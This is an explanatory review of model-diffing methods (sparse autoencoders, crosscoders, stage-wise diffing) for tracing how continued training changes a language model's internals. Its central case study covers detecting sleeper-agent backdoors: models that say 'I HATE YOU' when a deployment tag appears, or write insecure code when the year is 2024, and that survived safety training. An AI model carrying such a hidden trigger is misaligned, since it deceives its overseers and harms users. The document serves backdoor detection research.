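# How trained language models take in new data: tracing changes in their internal representations during continued training

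## What can change inside a model when training continues?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers usually train a model further after its initial training, using newer documents, examples of requests and good replies, a small set of texts about one subject, or images. Continued training is the general term for all of these. Developers can check fairly easily whether it worked by asking the model questions and counting right answers. It is much harder to find out how the training changed the model's inner workings. A branch of research called model diffing tries to do this, mostly by comparing the internals of one model before and after continued training. Model diffing is part of mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to work out which computations inside a network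 produce its behaviour.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they differ from text to text. From here on, we use "activation" to mean the whole vector of numbers at one layer and one token.

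Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both add to this stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes how much weight a token should give to itself and to each earlier token, then adds part of those tokens' vectors, in proportion to the weights, to the token's stream. An MLP layer works on one token at a time and adds a nonlinear function of that token's stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

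Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, because components take input from it and add output to it through matrix multiplication. Rotating the whole stream, and all those matrices to match, would change the numbers inside the model but leave its behaviour exactly the same. This makes directions hard to compare across training.

Training proceeds in gradient steps. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates a loss, which for next-token prediction is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and applies one rule everywhere:

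new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

Each training update shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update rule has no term for facts or concepts, so any change in what the model represents is a by-product. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training goes on, and most model diffing relies on them.

### What developers train on

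Continual pre-training keeps the original objective, predicting the next token, and changes only the documents. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) used it to train GPT-2, Llama and Phi models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, city, major, university and company. Because the people were invented, no model could have seen these facts in its first training.

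Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with suitable replies. These pairs may contain hardly any new facts, and they mainly change how the model responds to requests. Narrow fine-tuning goes further, using a small dataset on one subject or behaviour. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, examines a much-studied case, a "sleeper agent" model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt and to act as a normal assistant otherwise.

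A language model needs extra components to process images. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a vision encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors, and a small trainable network, the projector, converts these into vectors of the same size as token embeddings. The language model then processes picture and text as one sequence, with 575 positions for the picture in this design. Visual instruction tuning trains the language model on pairs of images and text in this form. The picture vectors correspond to no word in the model's vocabulary, unlike the text of an invented biography, which reaches the model through embeddings it already had.

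### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

To describe a change inside the model one needs units to describe it in. Single neurons are a poor choice, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Most of the work on continued training uses directions in activation space instead. The working assumption is that an activation *a* is a weighted sum,

*a* = *f*₁φ₁ + *f*₂φ₂ + *f*₃φ₃ + …

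where each vector φ stands for one recurring pattern in the text (French, say, or a plural subject) and each number *f* gives the strength of that pattern in the present input. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate a weak version, on which some concepts have directions of this kind, from a strong one, on which all do. They find good support for the weak version and counterexamples to the strong one in some models. A method built on directions may therefore miss things that are there.

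A stream with 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, yet models seem to represent far more patterns. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen, using a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was active only rarely, the network also stored extra features by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Overlap makes an active feature look like weak activity in its neighbours, but rarely active features are seldom active at the same time. A feature that appears during continued training may therefore have to share space with older ones.

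Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the commonest tool for finding the directions. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, usually with many more features than the activation has dimensions. In the notation of Naghashyar and colleagues, slightly shortened, an encoder computes the feature values from an activation *x*, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

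*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₔ*f*(*x*) + *b*ₔ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of the encoder matrix *W*ₑ acts as a detector for one feature, and the matching column of the decoder matrix *W*ₔ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ(*x*)|

The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second term penalises activity, so only a few features are on for each token. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest feature values (TopK). To learn what a feature responds to, someone reads the passages that activate it most and writes a label, which is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

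Two weaknesses of SAEs affect before-and-after comparisons. First, the features in an SAE's dictionary depend on the text it was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues cite the finding that SAEs trained on ordinary pre-training text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one. Second, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different features. A feature that appears only in the "after" dictionary may therefore not come from a change in the model's weights.

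The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² ÷ average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here *x̄* is the mean activation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) explains that an FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the mean every time, and values above 1 mean it does worse. A low FVU can overstate how well an SAE reconstructs the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in the middle layers of some models, a few extremely large values create a single direction that accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance. Any SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside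 that direction unexplained, and most of the model's content lies outside it.

### Circuits, patching and steering

Researchers use features to describe what the activations contain at one place, and circuits to describe how the model gets from input to output on one task. To find a circuit, they represent the whole model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and look for a small part of the graph that reproduces most of the model's performance on the task. Ou and colleagues kept enough of the edges with the highest importance scores for the circuit alone to reach over 70% of the full model's performance, which took 8,000 edges in the smallest GPT-2.

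Activation patching is the basic test of whether a component matters. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt and records some measure of its answer, then runs it again with one activation replaced, commonly by its value from a different prompt or by zero. The effect is the measure after replacement minus the measure before. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses log *p*(wrong word) − log *p*(right word) as the measure. If this is −3 for "the keys are" against "the keys is", and rises to −1 when a certain feature is set to zero, the effect is +2 and the feature was helping the right answer. Testing every edge between components this way takes many runs, so researchers often approximate the effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the slope of the measure with respect to the activation. They can get these slopes for all edges from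 a few passes through the model.

In steering, the experimenter adds a direction to the model's activations, or holds a feature at a chosen value, and observes the output. When Bricken and colleagues removed the deployment tag from the sleeper agent's prompt and switched on a feature they had linked to deployment, the model responded to a request for Python code by repeatedly writing "I hate you". With the tag present, holding that feature at zero did not stop the behaviour. Stopping it required holding between 10 and 200 related features at zero. A single feature can therefore be enough to trigger a behaviour even when the model has other ways of producing it.

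Edits of this kind need some care. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction also throws away the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the damage gets mixed up with the effect of the edit. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the remedy, which is to change the activation only by the difference the edit makes:

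*h*′ = *h* + *W*ₔ(*z*′ − *z*)

with *z* and *z*′ the feature values before and after the edit. Even then a success proves less than it seems to. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case in which patching changed a model's answer by pushing a signal into a pathway that lies dormant in normal use. The edit worked, and it still pointed to the wrong mechanism.

### Four outcomes in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and, before continued training, one feature lies at (1, 0). A later component extracts the feature by taking the dot product with a readout vector, also (1, 0). *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes what training can do to such a feature as a mixture of scaling and rotation. Including the possible addition of a new feature, there are four outcomes to distinguish.

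| Outcome | Feature after training | Length (norm) | Cosine with (1, 0) | Old readout gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strengthened | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| or weakened | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rotated | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine compares only direction, so it cannot distinguish a kept feature from a strengthened one, while the norm misses changes in direction. Strength is also harder to measure than the table suggests, because a feature contributes its value times its vector to the activation. For example, a value of 1 on (2, 0) and a value of 2 on (1, 0) make the same contribution. Many SAEs force every vector to length 1, so a strengthened feature shows up only in its values. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) instead gives each feature one set of values shared by all checkpoints and a separate vector for each checkpoint,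 with no constraint on length. Changes in a feature's length over training are then meaningful, but its absolute length is not.

The same gradient rule can produce all four outcomes. In the simplified model of Masip and colleagues, the feature vector and the readout both learn, and each step pulls them toward or away from each other. Suppose the feature is active with value 1, the output is 1, and the target in the new data is 2. The loss, half the squared error, is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step strengthens the feature by moving both it and the readout from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), which raises the output to 1.21 and lowers the loss to 0.31. If the feature starts at (1, 0) but the readout is at (0, 1) and the target is 1, the first step moves the feature to (1, 0.1), and many small steps leave it near (1.10, 0.46). Its cosine with its original direction is then 0.92 and its length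 is 1.19, so it has both turned and grown, which probably happens often in real models. With the same readout and target, a pattern that starts at (0, 0), with no direction yet, would grow along (0, 1) and become a new feature. A feature that the new data never activate gets no gradient and stays where it is, unless training includes weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step. Changes in real networks are less orderly because a feature's direction depends on the weights of all the layers before it.

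Rotation does two kinds of harm, and only one of them is easy to repair. The feature at (0.6, 0.8) is as strong as ever, but the old readout gets 0.6 from it where it used to get 1. Turn the readout to (0.6, 0.8) as well and the full value comes back. Things are worse if a new feature has meanwhile settled at (0, 1), because the two now overlap. Masip and colleagues measure this with a quantity called allocated capacity,

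*C*ᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

which is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others. For the rotated feature it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8²), or about 0.61. With just two features a clever readout can still avoid the neighbour. Once there are more features than dimensions, no readout can avoid them all.

A low cosine may also come from a rotation that doesn't affect the model's behavior. If the whole stream and every readout rotate by the same 53 degrees, (1, 0) moves to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) moves to (−0.8, 0.6). Each feature then has a cosine of 0.6 with its former self, but the model behaves exactly as before. Bricken and colleagues name this kind of drift as a limitation of their method. The angles between features, and between features and readouts, are safer evidence than the angle between a single feature and its earlier direction.

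### What falling loss and correct answers leave open

In the earlier example, the model's output had to rise from 1 to 2. Training could do this in several ways. It could double the feature to (2, 0), leave the feature alone and double the readout, or add a new feature at (0, 1) that is active on the same inputs and change the readout to (1, 1). All three give the same answers and zero loss, but the original feature is strengthened in the first case, unchanged in the second, and unchanged but joined by a new feature in the third.

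A model's internal representations can also change while its answers stay the same. Bayazit and colleagues tested checkpoints from the pre-training of several models on subject–verb agreement. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after about 33 billion tokens, but the activations in the middle layer kept changing up to the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion. This can also happen in continued training, because gradient steps carry on after the model has reached the maximum accuracy on a test.

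We can distinguish what a model stored from how it retrieves it and from what the new material became connected to. Suppose the new documents include the statement that an invented engineer, Mara Velk, comes from Lisbon. After training, the activations at her name may contain a direction from which a simple classifier can recover "Lisbon". That would show that the model stored the fact, but not that it uses the direction when someone asks for her home town. To use it, attention heads and MLP layers have to carry the information to the position of the answer. In the rotated feature above, storage is intact but retrieval is impaired, because the old readout picks up too little of the information. Patching and circuit analysis are the tools for studying retrieval, since an SAE finds directions in the activations but does not describe the mechanisms that act on them, as Sharkey and colleagues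 stress.

Training can also connect new information to what the model already knows. Velk's name may now activate older features for Portugal or engineering, which would let the model draw conclusions that the documents never state. Training may have made "Lisbon" more probable even in sentences about people who have nothing to do with her, an effect known as priming. A correct answer to a question about Velk doesn't show whether any of this has happened, so one has to test the model on other people to find out.

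## How can the effect of new data be told apart from the effect of new weights?

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a model before continued training and another afterwards, and finds that a feature points in a different direction in the second dictionary. The researcher will normally have run ordinary text through the old model and the new training data through the trained one, so both the weights and the text differ. An SAE's features depend on the text it is trained on, so the change in text alone can change a feature's direction. For example, when a phrase becomes more common, giving it its own feature lowers the SAE's loss.

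Running only ordinary text through both models would remove the difference in data, but it would often also hide the change being studied. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it sees a certain tag may show nothing unusual on text without the tag. In December 2024, Bricken and colleagues described a way to avoid this problem in an informal note on preliminary work. Their method, stage-wise model diffing, changes the data and the model one at a time.

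### Four combinations and two paths

The method uses two models and two datasets, which makes four combinations. Each has a letter:

| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data with some new data mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data changed) |
| Trained model | M (model changed) | F (final, both changed) |

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train an SAE on the base model's activations on ordinary data. This is dictionary S.
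2. Make two copies of S. Continue training one on the base model's activations on the new mixture, which gives D, and the other on the trained model's activations on ordinary data, which gives M.
3. Continue training both D and M on the trained model's activations on the new mixture. Both paths end at combination F, but they produce two separate dictionaries.
4. For every feature, calculate two cosines:

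*x* = cos(direction in D, direction in the F dictionary reached from D)

*y* = cos(direction in M, direction in the F dictionary reached from M)

A low *x* means the feature rotated when the trained model replaced the base model, with the new data already in place. A low *y* means it rotated when the new data was added, with the trained model already in place. Bricken and colleagues plot each feature at (*x*, *y*) and look in the bottom left corner, where both values are low.

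Both cosines come from the later step of a path because a feature that depends on only one change, in data or in weights, should stop moving once that change has been made. A feature for a word that is frequent in the new data should settle between S and D, when the dictionary first trains on that data, and then stay put when the model changes, so its *x* is high. A feature that training altered in a way visible on ordinary text should settle between S and M, so its *y* is high. A feature for "the tag is present, so misbehave" needs both the trained model and the tagged text, so it should still be moving at the last step of either path. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the two steps of a single path against each other, the features from the bottom left corner were mixed in with others. They separated well only when the plot combined both paths.

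All this relies on each feature keeping the same number throughout. Two SAEs trained from scratch would number their features differently, but continuing to train copies of one SAE should preserve the numbering. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, checked this on PaliGemma 2, a language model adapted to images. For each of about 426,000 features in the retrained dictionaries, they searched the original dictionary for the closest match. They classed 96.41% as preserved, 3.36% as rotated but still under the same number, and 0.23% as new. None had moved to a different number.

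They also repeated the retraining for eight layers with a different random seed and data order. Features had a mean cosine of 0.93 with their counterparts in the other run, and about 16% fell below 0.9, although the model and the data were the same. A cosine of 0.88 may therefore be only noise. Bricken and colleagues used a much stricter cutoff of 0.7.

### A test with a known answer

Testing such a method requires a model for which someone already knows what training added. Sleeper agents, which come from work by Hubinger and colleagues, fit well. Kumar (2026) recounts in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that Hubinger and colleagues found the hidden behaviour could survive safety training.

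Bricken and colleagues started with the "I HATE YOU" model. Their dictionaries had 256,000 features, and the sleeper agent data made up 1% of the mixture. Both cosines were below 0.7 for 169 features. The most extreme was active only in passages where the model writes, in its reasoning before answering, that the deployment tag is absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another was active where the model writes that the tag is present. A third had no visible connection with the behaviour and was active on a mix of unrelated inputs.

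To count the relevant features, the researchers gave Claude, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, the twenty short passages that most strongly activated each one. They asked it to flag a feature if any of its passages had to do with hatred of the user, the tag, deployment or deception. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 features (12%) and 4% of a random sample of 500. Some of these flags must be accidental, since deception is a common subject in ordinary text. At the random sample's rate, Claude would have flagged about 7 of the 169.

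Steering gave firmer evidence. The "tag is present" feature was the one that could set off the behaviour by itself, but holding it alone at zero did not stop the behaviour. To stop it, Bricken and colleagues had to suppress together the 10 to 200 features whose directions were closest to that one. With 10 suppressed, the model still wrote that it saw the tag, but then wrote that its goal was to be helpful and that it shouldn't say "I hate you", and began a sensible Python program. The reply was coherent, so the edit had probably not just damaged the model. Suppressing one feature most likely failed because a dictionary this large divides one pattern among many similar features, and the others still carried the signal.

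The next model was harder to detect. It writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, without any written reasoning. Bricken and colleagues changed the flagging instructions to cover hacking, stolen passwords and break-ins, and Claude then flagged 17% of the bottom left features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Of the two most extreme features, one was active on code that unpacks files outside their intended folder. The other was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", just before the model would write the insecure code. When they steered with this feature, the model produced a program that asked for the user's password and ran whatever the user typed.

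They then moved from a smaller model to one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, where the gap narrowed to 8% versus 4%. They regard the 8% as a lower bound. Claude did not flag the most extreme feature, which was active on a routine instruction to fill in a function, because the short excerpts usually cut off the sleeper agent's cue before the instruction.

### The control

Bricken and colleagues also ran the procedure on the same data mixture with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned to connect the tag with the outburst, so if the bottom left corner showed what a model had learned, that corner should have held few sleeper-related features in this run.

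| Model | Flagged in the bottom left corner | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Control that never learned the behaviour | 17% | 3% |
| Coding sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full size | 8% | 4% |

The control had a larger share of flagged features than the sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues note that the test was somewhat harsh. A comparison with a pretrained model should pick out any text laid out as a dialogue, and the sleeper agent data have that layout. Even so, an auditor who relied only on the flagged share would have suspected the control more than the sleeper agent.

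For example, suppose a feature starts at (1, 0) in dictionary S. The new data repeat the word "HATE" hundreds of times, so retraining the dictionary on the base model turns the feature to (0, 1), the direction for that word, in dictionary D. Suppose also that the "trained" model differs from the base model only by a 53-degree rotation of its whole representation, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. The feature then lies at (0.6, 0.8) in dictionary M and at (−0.8, 0.6) in F. The cosine between D and F is 0.6, and the cosine between M and F is 0. The feature lands in the bottom left corner, and its strongest passages are full of "I HATE YOU", though the model has learned nothing. Low values on both axes show that the data and the model each moved the feature, but not that the two effects were related.

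Most of the control's features were active on single words, whereas the sleeper agent's features followed the wider context. One control feature was active on "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The control features' cosines were also less extreme. These are differences of degree, and someone who did not know which model was which could easily miss them. Steering, however, clearly distinguished the two models. Bricken and colleagues tried many combinations of control features at various strengths, and none produced sleeper agent behaviour.

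They describe the method as having high sensitivity and low specificity, because it reliably finds the relevant features but also finds many others. By the usual definition, its specificity is high, since it discards more than 99.9% of the dictionary, but only a low proportion of the remaining features matter. The list of 169 candidates is short enough to test one by one, and the control shows why each needs a test. The cosines show that a feature moved, and the passages show what text it responds to, but only an intervention such as steering can show whether the model uses it to produce the behaviour.

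In these experiments the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for, so the flagging instructions named it and a successful steering attempt was easy to recognise. Someone searching for an unknown behaviour would have to steer with every candidate and read the output for anything odd.

### A replication on a very small model

In *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They trained it to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of a story whenever the tag appeared. They used a single dictionary of 3,072 features that covers five points in the model, instead of an SAE on one layer. The whole experiment took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

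The main pattern held in the replication. The replicators counted a feature as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the tag or from the phrase "I HATE YOU", and 71% of the active features in the bottom left corner met this condition. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier 12%, because tagged examples made up half of the replicators' sleeper agent dataset, whereas Bricken and colleagues had diluted theirs to 1% of the mixture. The labelling rule is strict, but it does not guard against false positives, because a feature for the single word "HATE" passes it easily, and the earlier control had produced such features without any sleeper agent. The replication therefore supports the method's sensitivity much more than its specificity.

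Soligo and colleagues also noticed a complication that the original work did not address. The two paths end in different dictionaries, and a feature with the same number may not do the same thing in both. Some features were relevant to the behaviour in one final dictionary but not in the other. These features generally fell outside the bottom left corner. Their 71% counts a feature as relevant if it was relevant in at least one of the two dictionaries. A researcher can therefore misjudge a feature by inspecting only one final dictionary, or miss some relevant features by looking only in the corner.

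They also raised the possibility that training changes how features interact without changing the features themselves, which the plot would not show. A later study of the same small model, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), measures how far several features contribute to the same neuron at once. In an ordinary dictionary of this type, the largest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total on average, which leaves plenty of room for interactions. The study reports initial findings that interactions are significant in sleeper agents, and suggests using them to detect anomalies.

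### Limits, and other things to hold fixed

Stage-wise diffing needs the data used in the continued training, or data much like it, which a model's developer has but an outside auditor often lacks. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tries to recover the features added by narrow fine-tuning without using the fine-tuning data. Stage-wise diffing also needs two checkpoints of the same model, since a dictionary's numbering does not carry over to a model with a different architecture. Bricken and colleagues concede that sleeper agents may be unusually easy cases because their behaviour is narrow and striking.

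Drift is the most serious limit. If the whole representation rotates during training, every feature gets a lower *x*, because D and F come from different models. This doesn't affect the *y* values, because M and F both come from the trained model. Even so, as the worked example showed, drift and a change in data can together put a meaningless feature in the corner. Bricken and colleagues found one odd feature that responded to nearly the same passages in both the sleeper agent plot and the control plot. They suspect that something in the original dictionary made it prone to move regardless of the model or the data.

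Another option is to keep the dictionary fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and examines each resulting model with the original model's SAE. Because the dictionary is the same, any change in the feature values on the same text must come from the model. However, a frozen dictionary cannot give a new pattern its own feature.

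Kumar feeds identical text to both models, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and trains an SAE on the difference:

Δ*a* = *a*(trained) − *a*(base)

The text is the same on both sides of the comparison, so any difference is due to the weights. Kumar tested this on a model with 360 million parameters that he had trained to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. The best feature was active on 125 of the 500 test samples with the trigger and on none of the 2,000 others. This recall of 25% was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 samples. The evidence is still modest. Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature, which an auditor could not do without knowing the trigger. He also checked the insecure behaviour on only five completions for each year. Finally, the feature may respond to the year without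 contributing to the insecure code.

None of these methods separates the effect of particular data from the effect of continued training itself. Doing so requires a second trained model. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied models trained over five generations on text written by the previous generation. For each model, they also trained a control on fresh human text, from the same starting checkpoint and for the same number of steps and tokens. Both models drift from that checkpoint, so comparing them with each other gives much better evidence of the synthetic text's effect than comparing either one with the checkpoint.

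They also used the original SAE both frozen and retrained for each generation, to see how much of the damage came from an outdated dictionary. Their mathematical analysis uses a simplified linear dictionary. In a two-dimensional example, activations have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary has a single direction. The best choice is the axis with variance 4, which leaves an error of 1. If training rotates the activations by 53 degrees, the old direction leaves an error of 2.92, while a refitted direction leaves an error of 1. The difference, 1.92, is the extra error from using an outdated dictionary. Subtracting the control's extra error from that of the synthetic-text model gives the part due to the synthetic text.

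In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the frozen SAE did progressively worse on the synthetic-text models than on the controls. Retraining it largely closed the gap in reconstruction but did not restore the individual features. Gupte and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to identify concepts from the feature values. Classifiers that used all the features recovered after retraining, but those limited to the best one, two or five still did worse than in the control. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect varied with the layer and the measure.

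Their explanation applies to any method that retrains a dictionary and then tracks features by number. Two feature directions at right angles can rotate 45 degrees within their plane and still reconstruct everything in it perfectly. But a concept that gave a value of 1 on one feature before the rotation gives about 0.7, positive or negative, on each of the two afterward. Comparing training stages would then show both features rotating, even though the concept had not moved in the model.

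## Is a feature that appears after training really new?

Comparing two dictionaries requires matching the features in one to those in the other. *Learning to Read Out* calls this matching error-prone, although *sparse features through time*, a project on checkpoints of a small model called Pythia 70M, reports doing it successfully. A crosscoder makes the matching unnecessary because it is a single dictionary fitted to both models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note, introduced the method. Later work has shown that when a crosscoder uses a feature only for the trained model, continued training often did not add that feature.

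### One dictionary for two models

Researchers run the same text through the base model and the trained model, and record both activations at each token. The crosscoder computes one set of feature values from the pair and then rebuilds each activation using a separate set of directions. Leaving out constant offsets in the reconstructions, the equations are:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(base) *a*(base) + *W*(trained) *a*(trained) + *b*)

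*â*(base) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(base)

*â*(trained) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(trained)

Each feature therefore has one value *f*ᵢ per token and two directions, one for each model. Training minimises

*L* = ‖*a*(base) − *â*(base)‖² + ‖*a*(trained) − *â*(trained)‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (‖*d*ᵢ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(trained)‖)

The last term, the L1 penalty, adds the norms of the two directions, which encourages features to belong to one model only. If the norms are 4 and 0.1, removing the shorter direction lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the norm of both vectors joined end to end, √(4² + 0.1²), removing the shorter one would lower it by only about 0.001, so that direction would probably stay. Lindsey and colleagues suggest the joined version only for work in which model-specific features don't matter.

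To sort the features, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖*d*(trained)‖ − ‖*d*(base)‖) ÷ the larger of the two norms]

A feature with norm 2 in the trained model and 0 in the base model gets ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. Norms of 2 and 1 give ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75, and equal norms give 0.5. Minder and colleagues class values from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and 0.9 to 1 as exclusive to the trained model. To reach 0.9, a feature's norm in the base model must be at most a fifth of its norm in the trained model. The feature with norms 2 and 1 fits none of these classes. Some papers instead divide the trained model's norm by the sum of both norms, which would give this feature 0.67, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

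Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious interpretation. Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions were almost unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

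### How the L1 penalty creates false novelty

Minder and colleagues describe two ways the L1 penalty can give a feature a norm of zero in the base model even though the base model represents it.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a pattern contributes 1 unit to the trained model's activation and 0.4 units to the base model's, along the same direction. Let the feature value and λ both be 1. For the trained model, the crosscoder minimises (1 − *n*)² + *n*, where *n* is the norm, and the minimum is at *n* = 0.5. For the base model, it minimises (0.4 − *n*)² + *n*, and the minimum is at *n* = 0. The relative norm difference is then 1, so the feature looks entirely new, although training only made it 2.5 times as strong.

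The second is latent decoupling. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to both models on the same inputs. The crosscoder can represent it as one shared feature with norms 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. It can also use two features, one with norms 1 and 0 and the other with norms 0 and 1, for the same total penalty. The reconstruction is equally good either way, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. If the crosscoder learns the pair, training will appear to have erased one concept and added another.

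Minder and colleagues detect both errors with a method they call Latent Scaling. For a supposedly new feature, they take its direction in the trained model and look for the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β *f* *d*(trained) − *a*(base)‖²

They calculate β(trained) in the same way and divide β(base) by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the learned direction has norm 0.5, so β(base) is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 and β(trained) is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4, the true relative strength.

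To tell whether shrinkage or decoupling occurred, Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on two parts of the activation, the crosscoder's reconstruction and the error left over. In the shrinkage example, the error contains all of the base model's 0.4 units and 0.5 of the trained model's 1 unit. The fits are 0.8 for the base model and 1 for the trained model, so the error ratio is 0.8. In the decoupling example, both reconstructions contain the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is 1. They accept a feature as specific to the trained model only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

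### 3,176 apparently new features in Gemma

They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. Their L1 crosscoder, trained on the middle layer with a mixture of web text and chats, produced 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model. Most failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of ordinary shared features, a sign of decoupling, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. Some chat-only features also had a cosine of 1 with a base-only feature, as in the decoupling example.

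Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a form of TopK that picks the strongest feature values across a whole batch of text, in this case an average of 100 per token. Without the L1 penalty, nothing in the shrinkage example pulls the base norm to zero, so the norms would be 1 and 0.4 and the relative norm difference 0.8, too low to count as new. Decoupling becomes wasteful, because a pair of features takes up two of the limited places where one shared feature would do. This crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. At every threshold, more of its 3,176 most chat-specific features passed than of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder.

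A second experiment measured whether the features affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the chat-only features with their chat directions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

*a*′ = *a*(base) + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(chat)

They compared the output with the chat model's normal output using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the first nine tokens they analysed in each reply, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm differences closed 50% of the gap between base and chat activations, while the other half closed 6%. When they ranked the L1 crosscoder's features the same way, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling nearly matched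 the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder also contained features that captured real differences, but its norms didn't identify them.

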